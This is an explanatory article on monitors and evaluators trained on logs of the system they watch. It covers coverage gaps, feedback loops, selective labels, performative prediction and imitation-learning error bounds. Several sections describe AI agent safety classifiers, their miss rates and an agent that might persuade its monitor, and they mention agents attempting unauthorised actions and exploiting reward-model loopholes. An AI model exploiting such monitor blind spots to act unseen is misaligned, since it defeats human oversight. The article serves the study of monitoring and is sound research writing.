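# Monitors and evaluators trained on the behaviour of the system they watch: sources of bias and ways to correct it

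## What is a monitor trained on the behaviour of the system it watches?

A monitor is a learned model that judges the behaviour of another system while that system is in use. An evaluator is a learned model that scores a system's outputs, often to train that system. Both learn from examples, and the easiest examples to get are records of what the watched system has already done, such as a drone's flights, a chatbot's answers or a programming agent's commands. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions or outputs, and this policy largely determines which examples the monitor can learn from.

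This makes such monitors different from, for example, a model that finds tumours in X-rays. A tumour looks the same whether or not a model has learned to recognise it. But when a monitor blocks an agent's command, the agent will usually do something else, which the monitor then has to judge too.

### The loop from behaviour to verdict

Most of these monitors come out of the same cycle:

1. The system acts.
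2. Software logs what the system did and the situation in which it did it.
3. People, or an automatic check, label some of the logged cases, for example as harmful or harmless.
4. Engineers train the monitor to predict the label from the log.
5. The monitor goes into use and its verdicts have some effect, which may be a line in a report, a blocked command or a training signal.
6. The system acts again, perhaps differently because of the verdicts, and the software logs the new behaviour.

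Some developers run this cycle on purpose. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. People label the outcome of each attempt and sometimes take over by remote control to correct a mistake. The engineers then train an evaluator on all the data so far, use it to improve the robot's policy, and run the robot again. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. The loop can therefore be useful, but it causes problems when developers treat the logged data as a fair sample of the monitor's future inputs.

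### Four kinds of monitor and evaluator

A failure predictor warns that a robot is about to fail. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, built one for a drone that flies between obstacles. The input is the drone's four most recent depth images, and the label is whether the drone crashed in that environment. An alarm makes the drone stop and land. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so the alarm has to come ten images before the collision. *SAFE* (2025) applies the same idea to robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The input is the network's internal activity, and the label records whether the whole attempt succeeded or failed. An alarm either aborts the task or brings in a human. Agia (2026),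 in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops some monitors that use no failure data and instead look for inconsistent behaviour.

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response and scores the response. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes training data that consist mostly of prompts with two responses each, with a label for which one was preferred. The researchers drop pairs that received equal scores. Developers then use the reward model's score as the reward when they train the language model further, so the language model learns to produce more of whatever the reward model rates highly.

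A value function estimates how well things will go from a given moment. In the laundry robot, its input is the camera view and the instruction. Amin and colleagues label each moment of a recorded attempt with the return from that moment to the end, which is the number of steps left until success, scaled so that 0 means a finished task. Comparing the estimates before and after an action shows whether the action helped, and the robot's policy learns to favour the actions that did. The estimates depend on who was acting when the data were collected. A skilled human operator might finish a half-folded shirt in a minute, while an early version of the robot might never finish it. At first the data come from human demonstrations. Later the value function shifts towards a weighted mixture of the demonstrators' results and the robot's own.

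Data are on-policy if the current policy produced them and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, including earlier versions of the same system, other models and people. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, between candidate answers sampled from the current model and answers sampled from different ones. It also reports that on-policy answers were not always more effective for training a language model on preferences, partly because the diversity and quality of the answers matter as well.

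The fourth kind is a classifier that reads the actions of an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. The classifier in *HazardAuditor* (2026) reads the execution trace, which consists of the user's messages, the agent's responses, its commands and their results. A trace is labelled "unsafe" if, for example, the agent attempted or carried out a harmful or unauthorised action. An attempt can count even if the environment refused it, but hostile text on a web page that the agent only read does not make a trace unsafe.

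*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, describes a commercial classifier that partly fits this description. The classifier checks the riskier commands of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the commands. The engineers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, and the post does not describe any training on the agent's log. But the engineers tuned it against logged cases of real misbehaviour, so the agent's past behaviour still influences it.

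Labels for such a classifier take a lot of work to produce, and user approval of a command is an easily collected but poor substitute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. When the company deliberately showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. A data set that used approvals as labels would mark most such commands as safe.

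### What happens to the verdict

The same model can do quite different things to its own future data, depending on how its operators use it.

A passive monitor writes its verdicts to a file and does not affect the system it watches. It stops being passive once somebody uses that file to retrain or restrict the system.

A gating monitor blocks actions or calls a human. The drone's crash predictor and Anthropic's classifier are both gating monitors. Anthropic made its classifier the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans from August 2026. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision back to the user. Blocking therefore changes the course of the session without changing the agent's policy.

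An evaluator used to train the system changes the system's policy through its scores, as reward models and value functions usually do. An error in its scores can therefore teach the system to repeat a mistake, which is a more lasting effect than when a gating monitor wrongly allows or blocks a single action.

### Four ways in which bias enters

Thin coverage is the most obvious of them. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the behaviour the monitor will have to judge, and a system that seldom misbehaves produces few examples of misbehaviour. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary commands from its own employees, but had only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A new case could be added only when the agent attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody captured and labelled it.

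When the watched system changes, old data about it become misleading, even if there were plenty of them. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model learns from the outputs of the initial policy, but the policy it scores moves further from that starting point with every round of training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers. Those answers may have lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the original comparisons. Replacing one system with another has a similar effect. *FailureSpot* (2026) catalogues robot failures, such as repeating the same grasp without progress or making large movements that lead nowhere, and notes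 that different robot policies tend to fail in different ways. A predictor trained on one policy's failures may therefore be poor at predicting another's.

Verdict feedback occurs when a monitor's verdicts affect what the system does next, and therefore the monitor's later inputs. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early and unusually clear case in a drone that flew through forests. A predictor scored each camera image by how likely the drone's vision software was to misjudge it. A score above 0.5 triggered emergency sideways and vertical movements without rotation, designed partly to obtain images under different conditions from those that had caused the alarm. The alarm therefore partly determined which images the predictor received next. Similarly, the programming agent makes a second attempt, which the monitor must then judge, only because the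 monitor blocked its first command.

Selective labels exist only for cases that somebody checked because of an earlier decision. The 52 cases at Anthropic came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it had been flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. That rate applies to harmful actions that came to light, and the rate for those that nobody noticed may be higher or lower. Anthropic later compared automatic and manual approval, but only among sessions that its safety software had already flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the automatic sessions and 6.3% of the manual ones. These percentages don't measure how common such harm is in ordinary use, and if the software flags the two sorts of session differently, the comparison between them is also biased.

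A gating monitor can also make a label impossible to collect, because once the predictor has stopped a drone, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed. Farid and colleagues solved this in their hardware tests by repeating each stopped trial with the predictor switched off, which by their figures meant 14 flights out of 30. Daftry and colleagues took their training labels from a stereo camera that ran alongside the drone's ordinary vision software, so the labels did not depend on any verdict. Neither solution is easy to apply to an agent that is about to delete a production database.

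### When none of this arises

All four biases disappear if the monitor is passive, neither the system nor its environment changes, and the labelled cases are a random sample. The training data then fairly represent what the monitor will judge. The monitor can still do badly on rare behaviour, but only because a random sample contains few examples of it, and labelling a larger random sample will fix this.

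Farid and colleagues came close to these conditions. They kept the drone's policy fixed, drew the training and test environments independently from the same distribution, and counted each flight as a single case. Their predictor was a gating one, but its first alarm ended the flight, so its verdicts could not distort later inputs. Under these assumptions, they proved an upper limit on the share of flights the predictor would get wrong. The limit was 12.8% with randomly placed obstacles and 15.4% with extra obstacles hidden behind others. In simulation, the actual shares were 10.1% and 12.5%. The proof would not hold if the policy changed, because flights under the new policy would not come from the distribution the predictor had learned from.

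### Measuring a monitor: precision and recall

The calculations in later sections all use the same invented case. An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 200 actions, and 60 of those are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%.

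Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because this monitor classifies 9,820 actions (98.2%) correctly, while a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. Farid and colleagues show the same problem in a small mathematical example, in which the predictor with the fewest total errors never predicts a failure when at least 87.5% of the training cases are successes.

Engineers often report two other rates. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through (1 minus recall), or 40% in the example. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 140 out of 9,900, or 1.4%. Lowering one usually raises the other. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of the real harmful ones. Adding a slower second stage that re-examines what the first flags cut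 wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Precision also depends on how often the system misbehaves. Suppose the agent improves and takes only 10 harmful actions in 10,000, while the monitor keeps its recall of 60% and its false-positive rate of 1.4%. The monitor now catches 6 harmful actions and wrongly flags about 141 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 30% to about 4%.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall. An operator who reviews the 200 flagged actions in the original example will find that 60 were harmful. But the 40 harmful actions that the monitor missed are among the 9,800 unflagged actions, which nobody has reviewed.

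## How does this differ from ordinary covariate shift?

Statisticians usually call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs a model receives in use differs from the mix in its training data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied it with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, where the mix of observed cases differs from that of the whole population. The usual remedy is to give extra weight to training cases of the kinds that are common in use.

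This remedy relies on assumptions that often fail for a monitor trained on the behaviour of the system it watches. The standard theory assumes that the engineers' choices of training data and deployed model don't affect the inputs that arise in use. It also assumes that the correct label for a given input never changes. Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows which of a monitor's problems weighting can solve.

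### Ordinary covariate shift and the weighting identity

Let $x$ be an input, such as an agent's command and its context, and let $y$ be its label, such as "harmful". Inputs have one distribution in the training data, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, and another in use, $p_{\text{use}}(x)$. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) defines covariate shift as a change in the input distribution while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same.

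Suppose that $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss, meaning the penalty for the monitor's mistake on a case. The average loss in use is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{use}}(x)\, p(y \mid x)\, \ell(x,y).$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x)\, p(y \mid x)\, \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\, \ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell].$$

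In this importance-weighting identity, the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is the density ratio, which is how often an input occurs in use relative to the training data. The calculation works only if $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in training and in use, and if every input that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the training data. If a kind of command never occurred in training, engineers have no examples of it to weight more heavily.

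In the earlier example, the monitor made 180 mistakes on the agent's 10,000 actions (40 missed harmful actions and 140 wrongly flagged harmless ones). If 9,000 of the actions were file edits and 1,000 were network commands, with 90 mistakes in each group, the error rate was 1% for file edits and 9% for network commands. If the agent then moves to a job in which half of its actions are network commands, each file edit gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each network command gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted number of mistakes is 50 for file edits and 450 for network commands. The operator should therefore expect an error rate of 5% in the new job instead of 1.8%, and can calculate this without labelling any actions from that job.

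### Why weighting often makes no difference to training

Engineers can also use the weights in training by minimising the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one. Whether this helps depends on the model class, the set of models that training could produce.

Suppose that 45 of the file edits (0.5%) and 55 of the network commands (5.5%) were harmful. A monitor that can't tell the two kinds apart has to give every action the same risk. Trained without weights, it learns a risk of 1%, the correct average for the old job, but training with weights gives 3%, the correct average for the new one. A monitor that can give each kind of action its own risk learns 0.5% and 5.5% from either mix, so the weights do not change what it learns.

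Shimodaira proved a general version of this. With unlimited data, the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that the model class does not contain the true relation between input and label. If the class does contain it, equal weights are best. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short explanation for a model that predicts probabilities and uses the usual logarithmic loss. At any single input, the true probabilities have the lowest average loss of all possible predictions, so they are the best choice for every mix of inputs, and the training mix doesn't matter.

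Real data are limited, which makes the choice less clear. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira recommends weights between the two extremes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) finds that if the model class contains the truth, no method can achieve a better worst-case error rate than ordinary unweighted training, even when the density ratio has no upper limit. It also finds that weighted training is the best method in certain worst cases of misspecification.

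A large neural network may still need importance weights, even though it can represent almost any relation. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that very flexible models have a large variance, meaning that their predictions depend heavily on which cases happened to be in the sample. Engineers therefore have to limit the model's complexity. They usually choose a model by testing candidates on held-out training data, and covariate shift biases this test too. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that misspecification does occur in practice. It also describes experiments in which weights affected a neural network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

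### When the training data determine the inputs

In the examples so far, the agent's new job had nothing to do with the monitor. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, drop that assumption. Their main example is a protein engineer who measures the fitness of some proteins (how brightly they glow, for instance), trains a model to predict fitness, and then uses the model to find a new protein with a higher predicted fitness than any in the data. They call the resulting problem feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

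1. The training cases come independently from one distribution, with inputs from $P_X$ and labels from $P_{Y \mid X}$.
2. The resulting training set, $Z_{1:n}$, determines a new input distribution, $\tilde{P}_{X;Z_{1:n}}$.
3. The test input comes from this new distribution, and its label comes from the same $P_{Y \mid X}$ as before.

This differs from ordinary covariate shift in the second step. The distribution of test inputs is not fixed until the engineer has collected the training data, because a different training sample would have led to a different model, and so to different proteins. The third step still holds because the fitness of a given protein does not depend on the training sample or the model.

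An evaluator that helps to choose a system's outputs is in a similar position. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, and accidents in the evaluator's training data make it overrate half of them by one point and underrate the other half by one point. Its average error is zero, but if the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, it will always be one the evaluator overrates. The accidents that caused the errors also determined which answer was kept. Under ordinary covariate shift, an evaluator's errors don't affect which answers it will see.

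Weighting can still work here, with a ratio that depends on the training set. Fannjiang and colleagues write it as

$$v(X; D) = \frac{\tilde{p}_{X;D}(X)}{p_X(X)},$$

where $D$ is the data set that produced the new distribution. Engineers may even know this ratio more accurately than an ordinary one, because they wrote the rule that selects the new inputs. However, the weighting identity now applies only to fresh cases from the original distribution. The training cases helped to determine the weights, so a weighted average over those same cases can be wrong. Fannjiang and colleagues deal with this by recalculating the ratio for many slightly altered versions of the data set, which lets them attach valid error ranges to individual predictions.

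### When the deployed model changes the data

Feedback covariate shift can be a single step from a training set to a new set of inputs. A monitor in use may change the data again each time engineers replace it, and may change the labels as well as the inputs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

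They describe this influence with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers set during training, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In ordinary covariate shift, the deployment distribution is fixed, whereas here it depends on which monitor is deployed.

In a simple example with a biased coin, a feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The model predicts that probability as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and its loss is the squared error. The number $\mu$ is the bias the coin would have without the prediction's influence, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome towards itself.

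Let both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ be 0.2, and consider coins with $X = +1$. While the model predicts 50% for every coin ($\theta = 0$), they land heads 70% of the time. A model trained on those results predicts 70%, but deploying it raises the share of heads to 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, and the share of heads rises to 74.8%. Repeated retraining moves both numbers towards 75%, where the prediction equals the share of heads and retraining changes nothing.

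Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It has the lowest loss of all models on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

For the coin, $\theta_{\text{PS}} = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.25. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every candidate is tested on its own data:

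$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The second formula minimises the performative risk. For the coin, this risk is $\tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta_{\text{PO}} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.33. The optimal model predicts an 83% chance of heads when the true chance is 77%. Its risk is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

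That result should worry anyone who uses performative risk to choose a monitor. Squared error penalises inaccurate predictions, regardless of how bad the outcomes are. A failure predictor whose alarms made a robot fail more reliably could score better than one whose alarms prevented half of the failures. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the framework doesn't require squared error, and developers can instead choose a loss that directly rewards a desired outcome.

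### When does repeated retraining settle down?

The coin settled because its response to the model was weak and smooth. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on fresh data converges to a unique stable point under conditions that involve three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data. A change of one unit in the parameters may move the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
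- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which is a measure of how steeply it rises on either side of its lowest point.

Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the coin example, the distance falls to a fifth each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

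Most monitors don't meet these conditions. The loss of a neural network usually doesn't have a positive minimum curvature in its parameters. The original theorem for finite samples also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is far more than anyone could collect for text or camera images.

A gating monitor causes a further difficulty because its effect on the data changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a drone in a certain position crashes 40% of the time if it flies on, but only 5% if an alarm brings in a human pilot. The alarm sounds when the predicted risk is 20% or more. A predictor trained on flights without alarms predicts 40%, so the alarm sounds and the crash rate falls to 5%. After engineers retrain the predictor on the latest flights, it predicts 5%, so the alarm doesn't sound and the crash rate returns to 40%. No prediction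 is stable, since any prediction of at least 20% leads to a crash rate of 5% and any lower one leads to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Engineers could avoid the problem by changing what the model predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) suggests that the bank could predict the risk of default at a given interest rate, so that its own decision becomes part of the input. Similarly, the drone's predictor could estimate the risk of a crash if no pilot takes over. This estimate stays at 40% whether or not the alarm sounds. But when the alarm leads a pilot to take over, no one can observe whether the drone would have crashed, so the flight provides no label for this estimate.

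### A stable monitor can be the worst one

A stable model can still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be so large that it excludes no model, and that the only stable point can have the highest performative risk of any model.

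The proof uses a simple example. In a one-parameter version, $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, deploying $\theta$ makes every data point $z$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. Let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be 1 and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.75, which is small enough for retraining to converge. Retraining treats $z$ as fixed and chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes the loss, which is $\theta = z$. If the first model has $\theta = 1$, its data are at 0.75, so the next model has $\theta = 0.75$, and the two after that have $\theta$ of about 0.56 and 0.42. The sequence approaches 0, which is the stable point.

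The performative risk is $(\tfrac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta)\theta^2$, or $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at 1 and −1 and highest at 0. (The negative values are not a problem because only differences in loss matter.) So the first model was one of the two best, each round of retraining produced a worse one, and the process ended at the worst possible model. Yet in every round the new model had a lower loss than the old one on the latest data, which is the comparison most engineering teams would make before release.

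This can happen in the example whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Below that range, the stable point is also optimal. The example is artificial, so we can't use it to estimate how often real monitors end up like this, but it does show that convergence is not evidence of quality.

Comparing the monitor's probabilities with actual outcomes would not reveal the problem either. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases it gives a 30% risk turn out badly. Perdomo shows that a predictor can be stable and calibrated, even within every subgroup of cases, and still have the highest performative risk while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Finding out whether another monitor would do better requires deploying it or simulating its deployment.

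### The theory in 2026

Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the same distinction between stability and optimality in their 2026 survey. Checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that the model produces. Finding the optimal model usually requires learning how the data would change under every other model, which is much harder. The researchers know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from a series of real deployments. Experiments use simulated data, or a real data set with an invented rule for how people react.

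*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) relaxes the conditions for stability by letting the operator switch at random between several models. Suppose the models come from a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Choosing one of them at random for each case is then stable on average, however abruptly or strongly the data respond. A single stable model may not exist, and where one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

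One algorithm of this kind retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. In the drone example, this stops the wild swings. The prediction hovers around 20%, sometimes just above the alarm's threshold and sometimes just below it. For the average crash rate to match a prediction of 20%, the alarm has to sound on four visits out of seven, since $\tfrac{4}{7} \times 5\% + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 40\% = 20\%$. An alarm that always sounded in this position would reduce the crash rate to 5%, a quarter of the stable solution's rate, but no amount of retraining would produce that rule.

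Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong feedback in another way. In his basic model, the average label for an input is $a\,s(x) + b\,h(x)$, where $s(x)$ is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, $h(x)$ is the deployed model's prediction, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two influences. If $b$ is 2, ordinary retraining roughly doubles the predictions each time and never settles. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, with strength $\delta$, so that each round gives

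$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,s + b\,f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 4$, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by 0.4. The process converges to $\tfrac{a}{3}\,s$, which ranks the inputs in the same order as the stable signal but has the wrong scale. A monitor that only has to pick the riskiest actions for review could use these scores, but they should not be read as probabilities. The order can also change if the feedback is stronger for some inputs than others.

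Hardt also offers a practical way to measure the feedback strength, $b$. In the basic model, $b$ is the ratio of one change in the predictions to the change before it. The coin's parameter went from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.248, so the changes were 0.04 and 0.008, which gives $b = 0.2$. This method fails if the environment also changes for unrelated reasons, as it often will.

Other recent work examines how far test results can be trusted under feedback. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect a sample, the wider population or both. In their worst case, the sample shifts to match the predictions while the population shifts away from them, so an operator who evaluates a monitor only on its first users could greatly overestimate how well it works. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reports that the same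 constant determines whether retraining converges and whether valid error ranges are possible once it has.

The basic theory assumes that the data respond only to the model deployed now. That is roughly true of an agent whose parameters stay fixed while a gating monitor blocks some of its commands. The assumption fails for a language model trained against three successive reward models, because all three have shaped its present behaviour. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "stateful" version of the theory for such cases, in which the next distribution depends on the previous distribution and the deployed model.

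The operator of a monitor can often run the same agent or simulated robot with several candidate monitors and record what happens. The banks and schools in this literature usually lack this option, since a bank, for example, cannot rerun a town's loan applications with a different credit model. Repeated runs should make at least part of the distribution map much easier to measure.

### When the correct label changes

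The drone's alarm changed the outcome by bringing in a pilot, but a better flying policy can also change the outcome without any alarm. Suppose the old policy crashed from a certain position 40% of the time and the new one crashes from there 5% of the time. The predictor receives the same images as before, but its old estimate of 40% is now eight times too high.

Weighting the inputs cannot correct this. Suppose the old data contain 1,000 visits to this position, 400 of which ended in a crash. The weight depends only on the input, so all 1,000 records get the same weight, $w$. The weighted crash rate is $400w/1000w$, which is 40% whatever $w$ is. The derivation of the weighting identity fails here because it requires $p(y \mid x)$ to be the same in training and in use.

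Hardt's proof shows that, as long as a model can give each input its own prediction, the best prediction for an input depends on the average label for that input and not on how often the input occurs. A flexible monitor with plenty of data can therefore cope with a large change in its inputs, but even a small change in the labels makes it wrong.

A weight that also depended on the label would give the right answer. Each recorded crash would need a weight of 5/40 and each safe flight a weight of 95/60. But calculating those weights requires knowing the new crash rate. Engineers can instead weight whole flights by how likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions, though this needs old flights that resemble the new ones. They can also start the new policy from the old positions, preferably in a simulator, and collect new labels.

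A label is policy-dependent if its correct value changes when the policy changes. The laundry robot's value function predicts such labels, because the number of steps left until success depends on which policy is acting. So does a failure predictor trained on whether whole attempts succeeded. In mathematics, whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer depends on which policy continues it, but whether a given step is valid doesn't depend on the policy.

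The answer to "is this action harmful?" usually changes much less from one agent to another. Deleting a customer's only backup without permission is harmful whichever agent does it. If a new agent attempts this more often, the monitor will receive more such cases, but the old labels for them remain correct. The same is true of a label that counts even a refused attempt as unsafe, because nothing that happens after the attempt can change the label.

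Even this label can change if the monitor's input leaves out something important. Suppose a monitor sees only the command that deletes a folder, not the folder's location. An old agent may have used the command almost entirely on temporary files, while a new one uses it on users' documents. A larger share of identical inputs is then harmful, and the monitor's old estimate is too low. Showing the monitor the location and the user's instructions would turn this back into a change in the inputs. A label can also unintentionally depend on later behaviour. Downloading an unknown program is harmless if the agent only scans it for viruses, but may be disastrous if the agent then runs it.

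The policy and the monitor can each change a label. In work on performative prediction, a prediction that changes the label while the inputs stay the same is called outcome performativity. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating. The help changes the pupils' chances without changing their past marks. A change of policy can alter the labels even if the monitor is passive, and it usually alters the mix of inputs too. Reweighting the data can then help with the change in inputs, but it will not correct the labels.

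| Type of shift | What moves | What stays fixed | Can weighting the inputs correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The label for a given input; the inputs in use do not depend on the training data or the model | Yes, if the training data cover the inputs in use |
| Feedback covariate shift | How often each input occurs, depending on the training set | The label for a given input | Yes, with a ratio calculated for that particular training set and enough coverage |
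| Performative shift in the inputs only | How often each input occurs, depending on the deployed model | The label for a given input | Only for a model whose effect on the inputs is known; the next model needs new weights |
| Outcome performativity | The label, in response to the prediction | How often each input occurs | No |
| Policy-dependent label after a change of policy | The label, and usually how often each input occurs | The question that the monitor answers | No; weights can correct only the mix of inputs |

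## When do a monitor's errors compound?

A monitor's errors compound when one mistake makes later mistakes more likely or more harmful; otherwise they add up. Errors can compound within a single session as a shift in the monitor's inputs builds up. After wrongly blocking a command, a gating monitor may have to judge a situation that is rare in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

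Most of the theory about compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a learner is trained to copy an expert's decisions. The expert may be a person, a slower program or a larger model.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. Engineers record the states (situations) that an expert met and the action the expert took in each, and then train a model to predict the action from the state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the usual loss for a policy that outputs probabilities. In simplified notation it is

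$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action $a$ in state $s$.

The average in this formula covers only states that the expert reached. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images of a car drifting towards the verge. If the cloned policy steers slightly wrong, it gets images unlike most of those it was trained on, steers worse, and drifts further. *Physical AI* points out that a low imitation error therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will succeed when it drives by itself.

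### Two bounds for one error rate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two limits on the damage. They use the following quantities:

- $T$ is the number of steps in a session.
- $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ is the learner's.
- $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$ are the state distributions of the two policies, averaged over the $T$ steps.
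- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over one of these two distributions.
- $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a session under policy $\pi$, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
- $u$ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause over the rest of the session if the expert takes control immediately afterwards.

If engineers measure $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, $d_{\pi^*}$, then

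$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

If they measure it on the learner's own states, $d_\pi$, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound has a short proof when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. When the expert controls the session, the probabilities that the learner would have chosen a different action at each step add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the probability of at least one disagreement is at most $T\varepsilon$. If there is no disagreement, the learner would have followed the same path at the same cost. If there is at least one, the learner may never get back to familiar states, and the extra cost can be as high as 1 per step for $T$ steps. Multiplying $T\varepsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound.

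To prove the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, Ross and colleagues hand control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the policy that follows the learner for $t$ steps and the expert after that. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right].$$

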